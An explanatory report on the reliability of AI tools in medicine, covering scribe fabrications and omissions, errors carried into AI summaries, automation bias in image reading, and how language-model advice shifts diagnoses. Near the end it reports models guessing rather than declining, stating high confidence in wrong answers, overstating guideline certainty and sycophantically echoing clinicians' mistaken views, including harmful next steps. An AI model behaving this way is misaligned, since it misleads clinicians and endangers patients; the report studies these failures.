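A fabrication, which most researchers call a hallucination, is a statement with no basis in the conversation or record. An omission is an important fact that the text leaves out. A distortion changes the meaning of something that was said or recorded. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who mentions in a note that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, only because the patient keeps asking about it. A model may then present the cancer's return as a possibility the doctor is actively considering.

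Researchers have counted these errors in different ways. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to rate drafts of their own notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. They also describe the largest sentence-by-sentence count, by Asgari and colleagues (2025), who had ties to a scribe vendor.

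| Study | Material | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences from notes by language models | 50 doctors | Fabrications in 1.47% of note sentences; omission of 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from one scribe, July–August 2024 | The physicians who saw the patients | Omissions in 18% of notes, fabrications in 11.5%, wrongly included or misattributed details in 9.3% |
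| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from three unnamed scribes, June and August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | At least one error in 31.3% of notes; omissions in 15.4% |
| Shah and colleagues | 719 ChatEHR summaries, September–December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 fabrications and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary; no count of omissions |

Even a low rate of fabrication per sentence can leave many notes with at least one. If 1.47% of sentences were fabrications, and fabrications occurred independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain one or more. The share would be lower if fabrications clustered in a few notes.

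The standard for what counts as an error matters even more. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict reviewing instruction with a lenient one and changed nothing else, the share of suspected errors that the AI reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error. Two clinicians checked 33 of the errors in the strict count and agreed with 32. They also saw 13 suspected errors that the strict review had rejected, and judged all of them to be real. Either the strict count is too low, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected error.

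The scribes in this experiment had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented names, sexes and dates that a hospital's system would normally supply. Excluding those errors, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%.

Most errors are minor, but the Davis physicians found that 19 of their 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of these drafts included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

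Omissions become more common as the source gets longer and the summary gets shorter relative to it. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had Llama 3.3 summarise several kinds of medical text and used GPT-5 to label the errors. The omission rate was 11.4% for consultations averaging 52 sentences and 61.0% for hospital records averaging about 359 sentences, which the model cut to a tenth of their length. Newer models may be better at choosing what to keep, but any model that shortens a record that much must leave out a lot.

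Doctors' own notes are an imperfect standard for judging AI notes. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the clinicians' notes still scored higher for every visit. For a visit about back pain, the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3.

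But these clinicians were writing for a study, not in a working clinic. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from actual appointments, and the AI notes scored slightly higher, 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The AI notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate. The sample is small, but the contrast is plausible, since a doctor with patients waiting writes a shorter note than one taking part in a study.

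### Who can still notice an error

A reader may notice and question methadone wrongly listed among a patient's drugs, but nothing on the page would prompt them to ask about weight loss that the note left out. They would have to know about it already, suspect it, or go back to the source. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions with all six scribes it tested, yet rated every scribe's notes good or excellent.

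Software that checks notes also has difficulty detecting missing facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges a transcript and tested whether they scored a flawed note below a correct version. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

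The evidence on human readers is less clear. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians, all co-authors, compare summaries with their sources. Without any aid, they found 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the fabricated sentences, though one clinician found only 20% of the omissions. The list of omissions came from GPT-5 and included only about 15% of the passages the clinicians marked, so part of the shortfall reflects disagreement about which information matters.

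Omissions may therefore be no harder to catch for a reader who has the source open and is looking for them, but most people who read a medical note do not check it this way.

The doctor who saw the patient can at least compare the draft with her memory, but that check is imperfect. The Davis physicians assessed their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a doctor who has forgotten a passing remark about weight loss won't notice if the draft omits it.

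The next clinician to see the patient has only the note as a record of the consultation. Two of the three AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested produced physical examination findings for consultations that took place by telephone. The doctor who made the call would know these were false, but a colleague who reads about a rash in the note a month later will assume that a doctor saw it. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe's note listed an aspirin allergy. An emergency doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. She could ask the patient about allergies if he is well enough to answer, but he can't tell her what a previous doctor found on examination, such as how his lungs sounded.

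The first clinician's corrections therefore matter a great deal, but little is known about how good they are. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of 960 drafts untouched. This does not prove they were careless, because about two thirds of the drafts they rated had no errors to correct. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no research had examined the edited notes that go into the chart.

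### When AI summarises notes that AI wrote

Liu and colleagues tested whether a mistake in one note spreads to later summaries. They used the records of 300 hospital admissions that predate language models. A model added a diagnosis that nothing in the record supported to each one, describing it as an unconfirmed possibility. Other models then summarised the hospital stay.

With the main model, Gemma 4 26B, the planted diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries if it was related to the patient's main illness and in 16.1% if it was not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility rather than stating it as fact, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases thought that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared in summaries,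 and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The experiment covered one round of summarising and used fairly small models, so it may overstate or understate what happens in hospitals with better models.

An invented example shows how such errors could add up. Suppose a record contains ten notes that AI drafted, and 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as at Davis. Suppose also that the clinicians who sign them catch half of these errors, which leaves one in 2.65% of signed notes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten notes contains a serious error is

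1 − (1 − 0.0265)^10 ≈ 24%

If summaries have a one in four chance of repeating each error, which is close to the higher of Gemma's two rates, about 6% of them will repeat at least one serious error.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. The same scribe may mishear the same drug name at every visit, and the same doctor may sign every note unread. In the extreme case, an error appears in all ten notes or in none. Only 2.65% of records would then contain an error, instead of 24%, but a doctor could not detect it by comparing the notes, because they would all agree. If each new note draws on the previous one, early mistakes carry forward and the error rate rises with each visit.

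A summary probably adds more errors than it copies from the record. ChatEHR's summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims, though many of these may have been trivial. But copied errors are harder to detect, because a doctor who follows the link from the summary to its source finds the same error in a signed note. Stanford's automated check would also miss them, because it compares the summary only with the record.

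### A summary or a skim

Many records are too long to read in full before a decision. About 65% of queries to ChatEHR involved at least 120,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, although computer formatting takes up part of that. Without a summary, a clinician would often read just the latest discharge letter and the medication list, then search the record for one or two words. This can also miss information, and could easily miss more than the AI does.

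One Stanford user described a biopsy that pathologists could not classify after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from outside Stanford, a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma, which led them to a definite answer. A hurried reader could well have missed that diagnosis, though a single testimonial doesn't show how often this happens.

A doctor who skims a patient's record at least knows which documents she hasn't opened, whereas she has no such reminder when she reads a tidy summary of ten years of illness.

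No published trial appears to have compared clinicians' treatment decisions with and without an AI summary of the record. The closest experiment is in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025). Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references. They answered 86.7% of questions correctly with access to the summary and 88.1% without it, and took 9.45 minutes instead of 10.30. Neither difference was statistically significant.

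When the physicians had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions, so it is mildly reassuring that their accuracy did not drop noticeably. But the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of several percentage points. The physicians also knew from the questions what to look for, such as the dose of a diuretic. In practice, a doctor who reads a summary before prescribing an anticoagulant gets no such prompt to ask about bleeding.

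## How wrong AI suggestions change the reading of scans, slides and tests

A radiologist who uses AI normally has the scan in front of her and can check the AI's output against it. Researchers test the effect of wrong output with reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images whose correct readings are known. Wrong output usually lowers accuracy in these studies, even though the clinicians can see the images, by anywhere from a few percentage points to nearly sixty.

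### Cancers that the software did not mark

R2 ImageChecker, an early program for detecting cancer on mammograms, marked areas that might contain a cancer so that readers would not overlook them. The reader still had to decide what each marked area was. In one early evaluation, the program marked about 90% of cancers, but it averaged two marks per case, so most marks were false alarms.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what happens when a computer-aided detection program fails. They gave 20 British film readers 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately chose cancers that the program handled poorly. It had put no marks on nine of them and had marked only the wrong places on another eleven. The readers did so badly that the researchers then showed the same cases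 to 19 other readers without the program, to check whether the cancers were just hard to see.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

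Both explanations were partly right. Many of the cancers were hard for everyone to spot, but readers without the program still caught more than twice as many of the unmarked ones. The extra misses by readers with the program are omission errors. Six cancers were probably invisible on the films. Leaving them out narrows the gap only slightly, with readers catching 33% of unmarked cancers with the program and 54% without it.

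The researchers added the second group later, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The group with the program included twelve radiologists and the other group only six, so a difference in skill would more likely have hidden the effect than created it. Readers with the program also recalled fewer women, healthy or not. This explains some of the missed cancers, but not why the gap between the groups was widest where there were no marks. Later experiments fit the same pattern. According to *The message matters*, a correct mark reduces misses, while a missing or misplaced mark leads to more misses than having no program.

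Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways in which a film the program left unmarked could mislead a reader. She may search it less thoroughly, or she may notice something faint, see that the program did not mark it, and decide that it is harmless. In the second case, she is using a detection aid to make a diagnosis. A newer eye-tracking study supports the first idea but does not rule out the second. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked less often and more briefly at cancers the AI had missed, and that their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) dropped from 71% to 39%.

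In ordinary screening, it can be sensible to relax when the program leaves a film unmarked. Suppose that six of 1,000 women have cancer, and that the program marks 90% of cancers and leaves a quarter of healthy women's films unmarked. The women with unmarked films would then include about 250 who are healthy and, on average, fewer than one with cancer. In the experiment, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody had told the readers that the program would fail so often, and few seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, five found the marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

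An average can conceal this sort of harm. In the trial that preceded the experiment, 50 readers had each read 180 cases with and without the same program, and it made no significant difference overall. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data by the skill of the reader and the difficulty of the cancer. They measured skill without the program as

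sensitivity + specificity − 1

where specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader does not recall. A score of 0 means that the reader cannot tell cancers from healthy cases, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

With the program, the 44 less skilled readers caught slightly more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. The six most skilled readers caught fewer of the 15 difficult ones, a loss of 14.5 points from a starting level of about 40%. That loss is based on only about 90 decisions, and the researchers defined the groups after looking at the data. They also picked the six for their high scores without the program, and people picked this way tend to score a little lower the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this had much influence, but it could still explain part of the drop.

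### Wrong ratings from a simulated AI

Current systems often suggest a conclusion as well as a location. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested such suggestions on 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The rating largely decides whether a woman goes back to routine screening, returns early for another look or has a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

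The first two columns of figures below show the study's results. The last two show calculated overall accuracy if the AI were wrong 30% or 5% of the time and radiologists reacted to each suggestion as they did in the experiment.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall, AI wrong 30% of the time | Overall, AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
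| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

The radiologists never rated mammograms without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also notes, so the study cannot separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice in the drop from 79.7% to 19.8%. If an inexperienced radiologist would have been right 60% of the time alone, for example, correct advice would have added about 20 points and wrong advice would have taken away about 40.

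Simulating the AI let the researchers choose which suggestions were wrong, but its errors may not resemble those of real software. R2 ImageChecker, for instance, correctly marked 82% of the cancers that readers found easy but only 27% of the difficult ones. Software that fails mainly on images radiologists would have misread anyway has fewer chances to turn a correct reading into a wrong one. A simulated AI can also be wrong about easy images, so using one may exaggerate the harm.

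The high error rate makes the overall loss of accuracy look larger than it would be with a better system, as the last two columns show. But it also gave the radiologists many chances to become suspicious. They might have followed a wrong suggestion even more readily if the AI had been wrong only once in a hundred cases.

### How far a number pulls an estimate

A wrong suggestion can do damage even if nobody accepts it outright. Pathologists often estimate the tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in a tissue sample that are cancer cells, because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated this percentage for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the prediction of a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors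 on the rest.

Psychologists describe the pull of advice with a simple weighting model:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

The weight w is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if she adopts its number. Solving for w gives

w = (final − own) / (AI − own)

If a clinician's first estimate is 30%, the AI's estimate is 60% and she settles on 42%, the weight she gave the AI's advice is w = (42 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.4. A negative w means she moved away from the advice. If the AI's estimate equals her first one, w is undefined and can't show whether the advice influenced her.

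Now suppose that her estimate of 30% is about right and the AI's is 10%. If she gives the AI the same weight as before, she settles on 22%. That is below the 25% that direct DNA sequencing requires, so she may wrongly conclude that the sample is unsuitable. Anchoring would then have led to a commission error even though she trusted her own estimate more than the AI's.

When Rosbach and colleagues fitted a version of this model to all 560 AI-aided estimates, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. People typically give advice from others a weight of only about 0.3. The experts' greater reliance on the AI is not a fault in itself, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a good way to reduce error. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit.

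The experts also distinguished good advice from bad to some extent. They gave the AI's number a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without the AI, because the first group includes many cases where the expert's first estimate was unusually poor, and a second look tends to improve such estimates. But at a weight of 0.30, the worse advice still pulled estimates away from the truth.

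The experts had a ten-second limit on half of the images. The weight they gave the AI's advice rose from 0.41 without the limit to 0.48 with it, which fits the idea that people rely more on advice when they have little time to think. A countdown imperfectly reproduces the pressure of a real laboratory, where a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult sample and hurry through the next.

### What an automation bias rate counts

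The main result of the pathology experiment was an automation bias rate of 7%. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. Among the 560 aided estimates, they found 38 cases (6.8%) in which the expert had been correct alone, but the AI and the expert's second estimate were both wrong. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates between 6% and 11%.

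In another 29 cases, correct advice changed a wrong estimate to a right one. When estimates are counted only as right or wrong, the AI's influence did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

This kind of error can happen only when the expert's first estimate is right and the AI's advice is wrong, but the denominator of 560 includes all the other cases too. If, for example, only 140 of the 560 cases had been at risk, the 38 overturned estimates would be 27% of them. A hospital that wants to know how often the AI will turn a correct judgement into a wrong one needs the rate over all cases, but the rate over cases at risk is a better measure of how well experts keep to a correct judgement.

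Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who says 27% one day may well say 24% a fortnight later, and the study had no second round without AI to measure how often that happens. In the older mammography trial, readers who saw the same case with and without marks made a different recall decision about 28% of the time, and part of that must have been ordinary inconsistency.

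The countdown did not change the rate, which was 19 cases out of 280 in each condition. In those cases, the aided estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 widely scattered errors in each condition, the difference could easily be chance. The increase in the weight given to the AI is better evidence.

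Other studies divide by the number of wrong suggestions, which gives much higher figures. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, short written cases with AI recommendations. The clinicians accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). They did not judge the cases alone first, so the 374 include mistakes they would have made without AI. The 50% here and the 7% for pathologists therefore don't show how much more easily one group is misled than the other.

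### Why some clinicians resist wrong advice

Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the pathology experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessments, whether or not the AI was right. This reluctance protects them from wrong advice, but it also makes them miss chances to correct their own mistakes.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) found only modest harm among 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in some countries also report on them. The participants judged X-rays of arms and hands from a pool of 21 examinations, first without AI, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

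Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. The fall was 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. Of the two overall changes, only the gain was statistically significant. Each participant saw just three examinations, often on a phone, so these figures are rough.

The choice of X-rays may explain why the loss was so small. Before they saw the AI's output, participants were right 62% of the time on the X-rays that the AI got wrong, but only 49% of the time on those it got right. The AI happened to fail on the X-rays that people found easier, so they had better grounds for disagreeing with it. In mammography, by contrast, the program failed on the cancers that were hardest to see.

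The task probably matters as well. A dermatologist classifying a photograph of a mole already has the mole in view, but a mammogram reader has to find the cancer first, and a film with no AI marks gives her no reason to keep looking. A clinician estimating a percentage can choose a figure between her own and the AI's, which is impossible when the answer is yes or no.

Expertise helps in most of these experiments. Students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's verdict in 33% of cases, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. Pathologists with more years of practice gave the AI less weight, although only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience. The exception is mammogram reading, where the most skilled readers' performance fell the most. This only partly contradicts the other results, because a reader who would have missed a difficult cancer without the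 AI does no worse when the AI fails to mark it.

The most striking difference between trainees and experts comes from only ten decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians and trainees decided from written records whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. For some of the records, an AI tool highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right in none of four decisions (0%) and fully trained clinicians in four of six (67%). If training made no difference, all four correct decisions would still fall among the trained clinicians about one time in fourteen by chance. One of the two records with a wrong suggestion also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, that said the child had autism. Two of the six people who saw that record with the AI's suggestion reached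 the right answer, compared with three of the six who saw it without.

Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians advice on chest X-rays that humans had written, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that wrong advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it had. At least part of automation bias may therefore be the ordinary influence of advice rather than a special faith in machines. In practice, though, AI can offer an opinion on every scan, while a radiologist gets a colleague's opinion on a few difficult ones.

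Distrusting the AI does not reliably protect clinicians from its errors either. In Rainey and colleagues' study, average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5, but wrong verdicts still made the students less accurate. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong in 11 of 21 cases, and clinicians learned after each case whether it had been right. Even before they got this feedback, they rated the wrong recommendations as less trustworthy than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what clinicians do.

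None of these experiments varied the AI's error rate while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show how clinicians would treat the rare errors of a very good system. They also do not show that AI makes image reading worse overall. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies, whereas randomised trials, including the large Swedish one in breast screening, found that AI support improved detection.

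## How language models' written reasoning changes diagnosis and treatment decisions

A language model's answer about a patient usually names a diagnosis, gives reasons for it and suggests what to do next, and the doctor can ask follow-up questions. She has more to check than a radiologist who sees only a box marking where to look on a mammogram, so she may spot a faulty reason even when the conclusion sounds plausible. But a model can also write convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis, in the same confident tone it uses for a right one.

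### Decisions before and after the advice

Doctors change their decisions after reading a language model's answers. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a heart tracing with subtle changes and a video of an actor playing a patient in their late sixties who had felt oddly tired and breathless after a walk. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's care and could revise each answer after consulting GPT-4. For two questions they read a prepared reply, and for the other two they chatted with the model.

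Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the right response to the first question, full-dose aspirin and referral to an emergency department. Another 62% chose daily low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days. After the physicians consulted GPT-4, accuracy across the four questions rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man in the video, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex to test whether AI advice would widen any bias, and it did not.

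No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so reconsidering alone may explain some of the improvement. GPT-4 also received a written description of the tracing that stated an abnormality some physicians had missed, though Goh and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. A bigger limitation is that the prepared advice was correct. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead, which would have confirmed the mistake most of the physicians had made.

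Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice affects physicians' diagnoses in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint that *NEJM AI* published in 2026. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three of the cases. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group read it, according to *NEJM Clinician*.

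The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final diagnosis, and for sensible next steps.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
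| Correct final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases for which both groups had unaltered advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. It presumably fell further among the physicians who read the advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can show how bad advice compares with good advice, but not how either compares with no advice. If these physicians would have scored 75% alone, good advice added about ten points and the half-wrong advice lowered their scores by less than two. If they would have scored 85% alone, good advice added nothing and the flawed advice caused nearly all of the difference between the groups. The group's later trial of warning cues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*,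 also had no group without AI. There was also no group of untrained physicians, so the results show that wrong advice still affected physicians after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped.

The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, in which 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, accepted half of an AI's wrong recommendations, also roughly tests whether seeing an AI's errors makes people more careful. The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong, and 28 participants (41%) accepted the fifth. Participants accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations, despite getting feedback after every case. The cases differed, so seeing the AI's errors may still have helped, but it clearly did not teach participants to reject them.

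Participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations (by 0.77 points on a scale from 1 to 7). They may have suspected a problem without being sure enough to reject the advice, because they had only a short case description and could only accept or reject. In practice, a nurse could ask a colleague or order another test. Most participants were also making diagnostic decisions that nurses do not normally make alone, and the researchers recruited them from a paid online panel without verifying their credentials.

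### Whether reasons help doctors spot errors

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI, and three other groups each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format. The ranges below separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was sound from cases in which it was faulty.

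| What the radiologist saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

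Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw a list, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it in 94% of cases with faulty reasoning and 91% with sound reasoning. They seem to have judged the conclusion without checking the steps closely.

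Part of the advantage came from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain answer. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it disappeared among cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

The list did worse than one might expect, since doctors list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven cases in the list format and four with step-by-step reasoning, and some cases may have been more misleading than others.

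As Spitzer and colleagues note, research has found that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor can still use the explanation to check whether the argument fits the patient, but a good argument is weak evidence that the model is reliable.

### Guessing and misplaced confidence

Language models often guess when they could say they don't know, and some do so far more than others. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test covers general knowledge, not medicine, and clinical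 tools that search documents first may behave differently.

A high rate of guessing does not always mean many wrong answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives five wrong answers. One that answers 60 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives about four wrong answers and declines to answer the other 36 questions. The second model is much less useful, but when it declines, a doctor knows she has to look elsewhere, whereas the first model's five wrong answers look the same to her as its 90 right ones.

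A model could output a confidence level with each guess. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* defines calibration as a match between stated confidence and the actual chance of being correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Several older models fell far short of this. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of their most serious errors, with rates from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* describes models that interpreted breast cancer slides with near-chance accuracy in one test condition. Their average confidence was 67.6 out of 100 and was nearly the same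 for right and wrong answers.

Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree may give a better signal. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites earlier work in which measures of this kind, given one right and one wrong answer, would have identified the right one 68% to 79% of the time. These measures are useful, but a model can make the same mistake every time, so agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

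Even an accurate answer can overstate how firm the evidence is. Guideline committees label some recommendations as weak or as based on poor evidence. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* examined answers about four European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy. GPT-5 reproduced the recommendations faithfully, but its wording could make them sound more certain than the guidelines did. Instructing it to match its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence reduced the problem. Makers of clinical tools could build in this instruction, which is more realistic than expecting busy doctors to type it.

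Confident wording may well make doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer. Sánchez calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Researchers could test it by giving doctors the same wrong advice in hedged and in confident language and comparing how often they follow each version.

### Agreement with the doctor's first idea

Doctors often include their own view in a question. In Goh and colleagues' study, one physician told ChatGPT that they believed the drug nifedipine was contraindicated and asked if this was correct. Models tend to shift their answers towards the user's stated view, which researchers call sycophancy.

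*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a clinician's notes change a model's recommendations. The study tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It was then given the case again with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis.

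When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often than before they saw the clinician's list, probably partly because they copied it. When the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate hardly changed.

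The misleading notes also suggested harmful next steps. Over 20 attempts per case, the average model repeated 58.4% of the mildly harmful steps and 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones at least once. It repeated only 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its attempts. But a doctor normally asks once, and if a supposedly independent analysis repeats her own mistake, she may take it for a second opinion.

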